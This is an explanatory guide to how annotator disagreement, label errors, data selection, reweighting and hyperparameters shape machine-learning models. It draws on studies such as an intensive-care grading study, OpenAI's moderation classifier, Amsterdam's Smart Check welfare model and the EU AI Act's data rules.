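Medical experts often have low agreement scores. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) collects examples from earlier research, including a kappa of 0.34 among pathologists diagnosing a type of breast lesion and 0.28 among psychiatrists diagnosing major depression. On the paper's scale for Cohen's kappa, values from 0.21 to 0.39 count as minimal agreement, 0.40 to 0.59 as weak, 0.60 to 0.79 as moderate and 0.80 to 0.90 as strong. These bands are conventions, and a kappa that is high enough for sorting film reviews may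 be far too low for deciding when to discharge patients.

### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues also studied how such disagreement affects a model. They used 60 records of intensive-care patients from the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow. Each record listed six features that doctors use to judge how ill a patient is, including heart rate, blood pressure and adrenaline dose. Eleven consultants (senior hospital doctors) independently graded every record from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, using the same patients and features each time.

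The 11 models were run on 2,600 records from an outside dataset, half from patients who left intensive care alive within the next hour and half from patients who died there within the hour. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, ranging from −0.01 to 0.48, so even the two most similar models agreed only weakly. Agreement was somewhat higher for the patients who died (0.28) than for those who left alive (0.21).

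The models reproduced their consultants' grading patterns. One consultant gave grade C to 2 of the 60 patients and grade E to 6, while another gave C to 22 and E to 1. On the outside data, the first consultant's model assigned C to 1.4% of records and E to 11.2%, while the second consultant's model assigned C to 12.5% and E to 1.5%. A hospital that asked only one of them for labels would have had no sign that the other's labels would produce a different model.

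Sixty cases are very few for five grades, and the second model had only one example of grade E to learn from. The models also reproduced their own consultants' grades imperfectly, scoring between 0.50 and 0.77 in tests on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against missed cases. Some of the disagreement between the models therefore comes from too little data, so 0.255 does not measure the agreement between the consultants themselves. Sylolypavan and colleagues call for a larger study with more balanced grades.

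### Improving the guidelines

Sylolypavan and colleagues list four possible causes of disagreement: poor information or unclear guidelines, lack of expertise, slips, and real differences in judgement. A team can address the first before it pays for thousands of labels by having several experts independently label the same small sample, then reviewing the cases on which they disagree. An expert who misread a clear rule needs more training. If the rule does not cover the case, the team adds to it, tries the new version on fresh cases and calculates kappa again.

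Röttger and colleagues describe disagreement under prescriptive guidelines as a "call to action". To act on it, it helps to know which rule each labeller had in mind. Most projects keep only the label, but *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers also record the guideline they applied to each item. If two moderators remove a post but cite different rules, the team can then find the confusion even though the labels match.

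Long guidelines take time to learn and consult, and a whistleblower revealed in 2021 that those for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages. No set of rules covers every post, so labellers sometimes have to use their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues also cite research in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels but did not eliminate it.

### Taking a majority vote

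Majority vote is the simplest way to turn several answers into one label. It works well if labellers are about equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. If three such labellers are each right 80% of the time, their majority label will be correct 89.6% of the time.

If one labeller is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 55% of the time, the majority vote is right only about 75% of the time, so the team would do better to ignore the two weaker labellers. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most labellers share, such as when most inspectors overlook the same kind of faulty wiring.

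The intensive-care study gives some evidence against simple voting. A model trained on the majority grades of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254 on the outside data. The researchers then took the majority of only those consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well, with an F1 above 0.7 on the original data. A model trained on these majority grades scored 0.438 on the outside data, higher than almost all of the models trained on a single consultant's grades. The researchers use "learnability" to mean how well a model can reproduce an expert's grades, and they advise teams to check it before combining labels.

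The test is weak. It counted grade A as a prediction that the patient would leave alive and grade E as a prediction of death, and always counted B, C and D as wrong. Half the patients left alive, so a model that gave everyone an A would have scored about 0.5, better than either vote. The consultants had also been grading how ill patients were rather than predicting what would happen in the next hour. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and more generous cut-offs, the selective vote was only slightly better than the simple one.

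Learnability is also a doubtful guide to quality. If a consultant gave every patient a C, a model could learn the labels perfectly, but they would be useless. A low score could mean that a doctor is careless, or that the doctor weighs the measurements in a way too subtle for a model to learn from 60 examples. A low score is therefore a better reason to talk to the doctor again than to drop the labels.

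### Discussing the hard cases

In adjudication, experts label the cases independently, then discuss the ones they disagree on until they settle on one label for each. This lets one expert change the others' minds. If two radiologists miss a small fracture and a third sees it, a majority vote gives the wrong label, but in a discussion the third can point to the fracture.

The method takes a lot of expert time, so teams often reserve it for the labels that matter most, as developers of a model for diabetic eye disease did with the images they used for tuning. Junior doctors may also give way to a senior one who is wrong. If the team keeps the original labels, it can check whether disagreements are always settled in the same person's favor.

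Some teams skip the discussion and let the most senior expert decide. Sylolypavan and colleagues doubt that such a "super expert" always exists in intensive care, but their evidence is indirect because the grades were anonymous and they did not know who was senior. They instead compared how well each consultant's model did on the original data and on the outside data, and found a correlation of only 0.51. This is weak evidence about whether senior doctors make better decisions.

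### Estimating who is reliable

A team can also estimate how reliable each labeller is and give more weight to the better ones. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to do this without knowing any of the correct answers. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote.
2. For each labeller, estimate how often they give each label when the provisional answer is positive and when it is negative.
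3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each case is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that one labeller is right 90% of the time, that two others are each right 60% of the time, and that half of all cases are positive. The first labeller marks a case positive and the other two mark it negative. The odds that the case is positive are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, although a majority vote would label it negative.

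Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels for at least some cases, and it produces the labels before anyone trains the model. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, combine the two steps. Their method learns a reliability value β for each labeller at the same time as it fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. It assumes that labeller i gives label y to case x with this probability:

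P(y | x, i) = βᵢ · P(model gives y to x) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

The formula assumes that labeller i follows the model's prediction a fraction βᵢ of the time and otherwise guesses at random among the K possible labels. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the observed labels as likely as possible.

Suppose there are four possible labels, and the model gives a 20% probability to the one a person chose. If that person has a β of 0.9, training pushes the model towards the label 88% as hard as it ordinarily would. With a β of 0.1, that falls to 8%. The method can work even with a single label per case, because the model learns patterns across similar cases. Someone who keeps contradicting those patterns ends up with a low β.

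Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on four collections of text labeled by real people. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 250 million parameters when training could draw on every label in the pool. The last column gives the same model's accuracy when it was trained on the reference standard, the labels the researchers treated as correct.

| Text | All labels, equal weight | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | REALM | Reference standard |
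|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

On two of the four datasets, majority vote did worse than training on every label. REALM did best on the first three. It made no difference on the fourth, the Reddit comments, as the formula implies, because trained people of similar quality had labelled them. With only one label per case, which makes voting impossible, REALM raised accuracy on the personal attacks dataset from 84.7% to 92.4%.

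The test conditions favoured REALM because each pool of labellers combined the people who agreed most with the reference standard and those who agreed least, with nobody from the middle. A typical project would have less to gain. REALM also estimates reliability poorly when there are only two possible labels, and it gives each person a single reliability estimate, β, across all subjects, although a doctor may be excellent on hearts and poor on lungs. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026.

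Both methods also share a weakness with majority vote, because they learn who is reliable from the labels alone. If nearly all labellers share a prejudice, it looks like a real pattern, and the few who lack it look unreliable. Ghiasvand and colleagues say their method is meant to represent differences in reliability, not opinion.

### Telling mistakes from differences in values

Whether a team should remove disagreement depends on what caused it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal if the question requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. A moderator who misses a slur because the post is long has made a mistake. Two people who understand a joke about religion in the same way may still disagree about whether it is hateful because their beliefs or experience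 differ.

Mistakes may account for only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that over 30% of examples in two datasets of people's preferences between AI answers contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. Collecting more labels doesn't always resolve disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people continue to disagree about whether one sentence follows from another even as the number of ratings grows. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites this result as evidence against treating disagreement as mere noise.

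A few checks can help separate the causes of disagreement. The team can show the same person the same case twice, weeks apart. If the answers differ, the person is unsure or careless. The team can also clarify the guidelines and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, it was probably about the wording. Asking for reasons helps too, since a labeller who made a slip will usually correct it when asked. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical check, which tests whether the labels fit one shared answer or several stable points of view.

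The size of a disagreement also matters, though ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors between neighbouring categories from other errors, because they usually reflect a dispute about the boundary. On the consultants' scale, a B against a C is a dispute of this kind, while an A against an E suggests that somebody has misread the record.

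Stable differences between groups are harder to interpret. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which non-Black labellers were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. The ratings by young adults and LGBTQ+ people may reflect their experiences and what they will tolerate. The non-Black labellers may partly have misunderstood the dialect, and ratings based on a misunderstanding are errors even if they are systematic and widely shared. Judging whether labellers misunderstood the dialect takes someone who knows it.

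Labels should not always reflect experts' disagreements, even when those come from real differences in values. If a platform has adopted a content rule, a moderator who thinks the rule is too strict should still label according to it. Otherwise, the model will enforce a mixture of the rule and the moderators' objections. But the company should give moderators another way to object, because if many of them find the same rule unreasonable, that may be a good reason to change it.

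### Keeping the disagreement in the training data

If people's different answers are all legitimate, a team can train on the full distribution of answers. Suppose 6 of 10 people find a post hateful. A majority label would push the model's score towards 1. With a soft label of 0.6, the model instead learns to predict what share of people would find a post hateful, and the policy owner can decide what share is enough to remove it.

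Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured the benefit of soft labels on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people. The task was to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Soft labels barely changed how often the model's top answer matched the most common human one (77.8%, against 76.9% with majority labels), and chance could explain the difference. But they raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and actual human disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64.

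A simpler option, called label smoothing, is to make every label slightly uncertain, for instance by replacing 1 with 0.9 throughout. Kohli tried five strengths of smoothing, and the correlation never exceeded 0.49. Smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every label, so a model cannot learn from it which cases are controversial.

So soft labels are worth collecting if someone will use the information about disagreement, for example, to send controversial posts to a human moderator. If the system only acts on the most likely answer, Kohli's results give little reason to collect them.

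### How many people should label each case?

The right number of labels per case depends on what the labels are for, but machine-learning teams commonly collect three to five. According to *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), this number comes from earlier research on training models, but teams have also adopted it for testing them.

Kohli found that, for training on soft labels, about 10 people per case gave most of the improvement in matching the overall spread of answers. Learning which cases divide people took 20 to 50 people per case. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ for other tasks.

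To study how test data should be labelled, Pandita, Korn and colleagues simulated a choice between two models, one that answered just as the human population does and one that did the same with some noise added. They varied the number of cases and the number of labellers per case to see which combinations reliably identified the better model. For each of their datasets, no more than 1,000 labels in total were needed with at least one way of scoring the models, and the design that needed the fewest labels almost always had more than 10 labellers per case. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) advise teams to add cases if they only want to know whether a model matches the majority, and to add labellers if they care about the range of opinion.

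That simulation assumed that every label was independent. In practice, one person labels many cases, and a strict person is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. For a set of social media comments labelled in batches of 20, this raised the number of labels needed to compare two models' accuracy from 500 to 2,500, though the best design still used one label per comment. For a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, comparing accuracy took 5,000 labels, with 40 people rating each conversation. The advice to use more than 10 labellers therefore does not apply to every dataset.

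An earlier paper on ranking systems by human ratings, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), also found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The paper compared only one rating per document with two, so it does not rule out a benefit from 10 or 20 ratings.

A team can make its own estimate from a small pilot if the labels are numerical ratings. Let r be the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k people's ratings, meaning how closely it would match the average from k other people:

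reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

If r is 0.39, five people give a reliability of 0.76, but if r is 0.20, it takes 12 people to reach 0.75. *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which people rate drawings made by language models, applied this method to a pilot of 30 drawings. To reach 0.75 even on a cautious estimate from the pilot, it needed 12 people to rate creativity and 8 to rate whether the drawing was recognisable.

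These numbers are affordable with crowd workers but much less so with consultants. Twelve consultants grading 1,000 patients would make 12,000 judgements, and *Who and What?* (2026) acknowledges that even research groups using ordinary labellers may struggle. Cost is one reason teams now ask language models to write some of the labels. A team with limited expert hours can collect one label for most of the training cases and ask several experts to label a smaller shared set. It can use the shared set to find gaps in the guidelines and estimate how reliable each expert is. After adjudication, the shared cases can also provide the reference standard for tuning and testing, as long as the team uses different cases for each.

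## What changes when people select, clean or reweight the training data?

After collecting labels, a team still has to decide which examples to train on, which labels to correct and how much weight to give each example. These decisions can change a model's behaviour even if the features and training method stay the same.

### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose 100 cases have identical features and 70 of them are truly positive. If careless labellers get 20% of the labels wrong at random, they mark 14 of the positive cases as negative and 6 of the 30 negative cases as positive, which leaves 62 positive labels. A well-fitted model would score these cases at 0.62 instead of 0.70, and "positive" would still be the more likely label. If experts instead label every negative case correctly but miss half of the positive ones, only 35 positive labels remain. The score would drop to 0.35,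 and "negative" would become the more likely label.

The experts made 35 mistakes and the careless labellers made 20, but the result also depends on which cases were mislabelled. If all 20 random mistakes had fallen on positive cases, 50 positive labels would have remained and the model would have had no majority answer.

If labellers get a fraction e of labels wrong at random and the true share of positives is p, the recorded share is

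e + (1 − 2e) · p

If a fraction e of the labels is flipped at random, and e is below one half, the model's scores move towards 0.5 but stay in the same order. A team that knows e can reverse this. For example, if e is 0.20, a score of 0.62 becomes (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.70. To correct a systematic error, the team would need to know how often labellers miss positive cases of each kind, and that rate may differ between districts or patient groups.

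More data helps with random errors. With only five cases of this type, the majority label is wrong 16% of the time if the labels are clean and 28% of the time if a fifth of them are flipped. With about 100 cases, the majority label is wrong less than 1% of the time, even with a fifth of the labels flipped. But the experts' labels would still settle at 35% positive, however many cases they looked at.

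Random label errors do more harm when the positive class is rare. If 100 posts out of 10,000 contain threats and labellers flip 20% of all labels, 80 threats would keep their label and 1,980 harmless posts would be labelled as threats, so fewer than 4% of the posts labelled as threats would contain one.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI encountered noisy labels while building a model to detect hate, violence, self-harm and other unwanted text. The team had a language model write extra examples, twice as many as were in its existing labelled set, and labelled each one mostly by what the prompt had asked for, without checking the result. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. Earlier researchers had found such data helpful, but many of them started with only a handful of labels, while OpenAI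 already had a large, carefully labelled set.

### Finding suspect labels

OpenAI also searched its existing labels for mistakes. From time to time, the team split its training set in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. The team flagged every example whose label disagreed with the prediction, and auditors checked a random portion of the flagged examples. If more than 30% of that portion were mislabelled, people relabelled all the flagged examples.

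*Confident Learning* (2019) turns this idea into a statistical method. As in OpenAI's procedure, a model scores only examples it was not trained on. The method then sets a threshold for each category, equal to the average probability the model gives that category among examples labelled with it. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "acceptable" comments and 0.6 for "abusive" ones, because the model's predictions are generally less confident for abuse. If a comment labelled acceptable gets a 0.7 probability of being abusive, it exceeds the threshold for abuse and the method flags it as probably mislabelled. A comment labelled abusive with a 0.7 probability of being acceptable isn't flagged, because the threshold for acceptable comments is 0.9.

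Counting the examples with each pair of recorded and probable labels gives an estimate of how often labellers confuse one category with another. The paper reports many label problems in widely used datasets, including ImageNet (photographs), Amazon Reviews and MNIST (handwritten digits). Models also performed better when trained on cleaned data.

Influence functions trace a model's mistakes back to particular training examples. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics into modern machine learning in 2017. They estimate how much the loss on a test case would change if the team deleted one training example and fitted the model again. Refitting for every example would take far too long, so the method uses an approximation:

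change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · g(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(train)

Each g is a gradient, which lists how the loss on that example responds to a small change in each parameter. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the fitted parameters, and n is the number of training examples. If the result is negative, deleting the training example would improve the prediction, so its label is worth checking. For example, if a simple model predicts the average of 100 house prices, mistyping one $300,000 price as $30 million raises the prediction by $297,000, and the influence of that entry would stand out. The approximation can be rough in large neural networks.

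Methods for finding mislabeled data flag labels that clash with the pattern in the rest of the data, so they miss errors that are part of the pattern. Suppose 100 buildings have the same hidden wiring fault, but inspectors recorded it in only 5 and passed the other 95. The model learns that such buildings have a 5% chance of a violation. A search for suspect labels would flag the five correct ones, and if the team changed those to passes, the data would contain no record of the fault.

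People and error-finding tools can also identify different errors in datasets of ordinary photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, did not match well with those that people recognised. The paper advises caution about using the tool in place of human judgements.

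Audits have a similar weakness. Markov and colleagues found random checks uninformative because almost all the text was harmless, so annotators could score high accuracy without spotting a single violation. For each category, they instead checked 10 examples that annotators had labelled as violations and 10 that the model scored above 50%. This catches false alarms and many violations that annotators missed, but not any that the model missed too. To find those, a team needs evidence from outside the labels, such as a second inspector with better equipment who visits a random sample of buildings.

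### When the labels are right but the mix is wrong

OpenAI's model sometimes classified the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. Markov and colleagues think the training data may explain this, because 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase were hateful. The model could have learned to associate the phrase itself with hate even if every label was correct.

To see which words the model relied on, the team removed words from training examples one by one until the score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the key words and phrases found this way were unsafe, and staff reviewed the rest by hand. As one fix, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object. Sentences about groups were labelled hateful and those about objects safe, so neither the insult nor the group's name alone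 was enough to predict the label.

The table shows how the model's performance on OpenAI's own traffic changed as the team added data. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve. They range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 labelled examples of real traffic |
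|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

Adding real traffic helped more than adding synthetic examples in seven of the eight categories the team measured, even though there was less real traffic. The public examples were mostly shorter than the text OpenAI received, and many came from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia. The order in which the data was added may explain some of the difference, because the team did not test real traffic without the synthetic examples.

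### Cases that nobody examined

Public agencies often cannot choose a representative training set because they know outcomes only for cases that earlier officials chose to examine. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Leaving out the unexamined cases, such as Paterson's uninspected buildings, avoids treating them as safe, but it does not make the remaining cases representative.

Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 self-employed applicants and 1,000 employees, and 100 people in each group have made a serious error. Officials distrust the self-employed and investigate 200 of them on slight suspicion, finding 40 errors. They investigate only 50 employees, all on strong evidence, and find 30 errors. The investigation records therefore show errors for 20% of the self-employed and 60% of the employees. A model trained on these records would rate employees as three times as risky,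 even though both groups have the same error rate and the officials distrusted the self-employed.

Reweighting cannot fully correct the bias from officials choosing whom to investigate if they acted on information that never reached the database, such as an evasive answer in an interview. Investigating a random sample can avoid that bias, which is why the IRS's randomly chosen tax audits were useful for comparing prediction targets. But random checks mean investigating people whom nobody suspects, which can be distressing for welfare applicants.

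### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to flag welfare applications for further investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the findings of its 2025 investigation with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants.

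The model used 15 features, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnic background. It sent any application scoring above 0.56 for further investigation. The City of Amsterdam explains in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that an enforcement employee then checked the application. An investigator could ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

The training examples were past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgement.

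The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The figures below are for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
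| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. On this measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

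The caseworkers had been somewhat less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, so the model did not simply copy them. Selective labels are one possible explanation. If caseworkers demanded stronger evidence before investigating a non-Dutch applicant, a larger share of those investigations would have found a problem, making the group look riskier in the records. The rates in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. This gap is consistent with selective labels, but also with a real difference between the groups or with biased labels.

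The city then reweighted the training data, multiplying each example's loss by a number so that some examples counted for more. If 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants have a positive label, a common formula gives a weight of 0.83 to positive non-Western and negative Western examples, and 1.25 to the others. Positives then make up 50% of each group's total weight, so the model is less likely to score the groups differently. Amsterdam moved the weights in these directions, and the share of people wrongly flagged became almost the same in both groups.

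However, the gap for full-time parents grew, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. The proven result is narrower than Lighthouse Reports' claim that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed. If the true rates differ between groups and the model makes mistakes, it cannot equalise all three of the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong and the share of real cases missed. It can sometimes improve one of these without worsening another.

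From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly went up, while the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

The make-up of the training set can explain the extra investigations. If the model learned from data that were half positive and the true rate among applicants was 7%, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that an application merited investigation. For a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that past investigations otherwise resembled new applications, which is doubtful, but it shows how far off the scores could be, and reweighting by nationality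 did not correct this problem.

Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The published data do not show why the bias reversed. The journalists also had to rely on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, the pilot is good evidence that error rates balanced on old data may not stay balanced on new applicants.

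### Sending experts the uncertain cases

Active learning also produces an unrepresentative training set, but on purpose. A model scores a large pool of unlabelled cases, experts label those with scores close to 0.5, the team retrains the model, and the process repeats. These cases lie near the model's boundary between two answers, so their labels tend to change the model most. In logistic regression, each example shifts the parameters in proportion to the gap between its score and its label (0 or 1). The gap is 0.5 for a case scored 0.5, whichever label the expert chooses, but averages only about 0.04 for cases scored 0.98 if 98% of them are positive.

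OpenAI needed a targeted way to choose text for labeling because some categories were rare. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the prompts it sampled, so an annotator reading 10,000 random prompts would find about four examples. Markov and colleagues combined three ways of choosing text to label: random selection, text the model scored as a likely violation, and text the model was unsure about. They compared this mixture with random selection alone, starting from 6,000 public examples and adding about 2,000 pieces of real traffic in each of three rounds.

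About 40% of the actively chosen text broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random text. A batch of 2,000 examples would contain about 13 hateful threats if actively chosen (0.67%) and fewer than one if random (0.03%). The model also improved more in every category with the actively chosen text. That text included both uncertain cases and likely violations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the uncertain cases contributed.

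A model can also be confidently wrong. If it gives coded threats a score of 0.01, a search for uncertain cases will never select them for an expert to label. The random part of OpenAI's mixture gives those threats some chance of reaching an annotator and keeps part of the training set similar to real traffic.

### Google's advertising experiments

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how a team at Google applied active learning to language models that detect unsafe ads. A language model first labels a large set of ads using a written description of a category, such as clickbait. The system groups similar ads within each label and finds where clickbait groups overlap with harmless ones. It then sends experts pairs of very similar ads that received different labels. The team uses some of the experts' answers to fine-tune the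 model and the rest to test it. The team repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The researchers tested two models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on an easier task and a harder one. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The table gives agreement as kappa.

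| Agreement measured | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd labels with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The expert sets had about 450 training examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. Training on them raised the larger model's agreement with experts by 55 to 65%. The smaller model did no better than with crowd labels, though it needed far fewer expert labels. No model agreed with experts nearly as much as experts agreed with each other.

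Going from 100,000 examples to 450 or 250 cuts the training set by a factor of about 220 to 400. Krause and Chang call this three orders of magnitude, which overstates it. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which they report reductions of up to four orders of magnitude but give no data. The saving in expert time is also smaller than the reduction in training examples, because pairs of experts rated the examples and the training counts leave out about 250 and 150 test examples.

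The experiment changed several things at once. The small sets had better labellers, more borderline cases and about 40% positive examples, versus about 5% in the crowd sets. Google did not report a test with 450 randomly chosen ads labelled by experts, or with borderline ads labelled by the crowd, so these results don't show how much the selection method contributed. The test cases also came from the same selection process, which makes them harder than ordinary ads. Krause and Chang say that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement has a kappa above 0.8, although the larger model improved on the harder task with a kappa of 0.78.

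### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text. Models like Smart Check probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for benefits. Providers must manage how they collect, label, clean and update their training, validation and testing data. They must state their assumptions about what the data measure, examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps against any they find. The Act specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, such as when a risk score determines which people an agency will have labels for next year.

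The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for its purpose. Amsterdam had looked for bias and tried to correct it, but it might have struggled to show that its past investigations were representative of applicants. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate and specifies no fairness measure, so providers would still have to choose a measure, as Amsterdam did.

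Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved the AI Act's rules on using such data for this purpose to a new Article 4a. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers and deployers of AI systems in general may now use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if strictly necessary. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could.

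The same law postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in use before its date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. It also notes a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities.

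## Which behaviours can be changed through hyperparameters?

After choosing a target, labels and training cases, a team still has to choose hyperparameters, the settings that stay fixed while training adjusts a model's parameters. Hyperparameters affect how much evidence it takes for a model to treat a group of cases differently, and whether the model can use fine details in the data, but they can't specify what it should predict. Teams usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on the tuning set, so the result also depends on which cases are in that set and how the team scores the predictions.

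### Learning rate, training length and model size

The learning rate scales each step of gradient descent, and the training length is the number of steps. Suppose a model predicts how long patients stay in hospital. It has one parameter for each of two groups, equal to the predicted difference between that group's stays and a standard length. Both parameters start at zero. One group makes up 99% of the training data and the other 1%. With squared error as the loss, each step closes a fraction 2ηs of the gap between a group's parameter and the group's average difference in the data, where η is the learning rate and s is the group's share of the data.

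If the learning rate η is 0.5, the first step closes 99% of the gap for the large group and 1% for the small one. The small group's gap is about 10% closed after 10 steps, 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 500. Engineers often stop training early because later steps also fit noise in the training data. In this example, a model stopped early would learn the common pattern but miss most of the rare one. Halving the learning rate would slow the small group's progress about as much as halving the number of steps. With a learning rate above about 1, each step would overshoot the large group's value by more than the last, and training would never converge.

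Model size limits how many distinctions a model can make. A decision tree with two levels of yes-or-no questions can sort buildings into up to four groups, while one with ten levels can sort them into up to 1,024. If the deeper tree used all its groups for San José's 4,593 properties, each group would contain about 4.5 properties on average. The tree could pick out a rare kind of dangerous building, but it could also base a general rule on one landlord's bad year.

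Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested which settings matter most for differences between groups. They trained image classifiers on seven datasets, including photographs of faces and skin conditions, and compared results by characteristics such as gender, age and skin type. The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), its learning rate, and starting from a network already trained on other pictures all had clear effects on both overall accuracy and the gaps between groups. Network depth, batch size (the number of examples used for each step) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) had weaker or less consistent effects. No optimiser was best on every dataset, as plain gradient descent suited a set of celebrity photographs and Adam suited one of the skin datasets.

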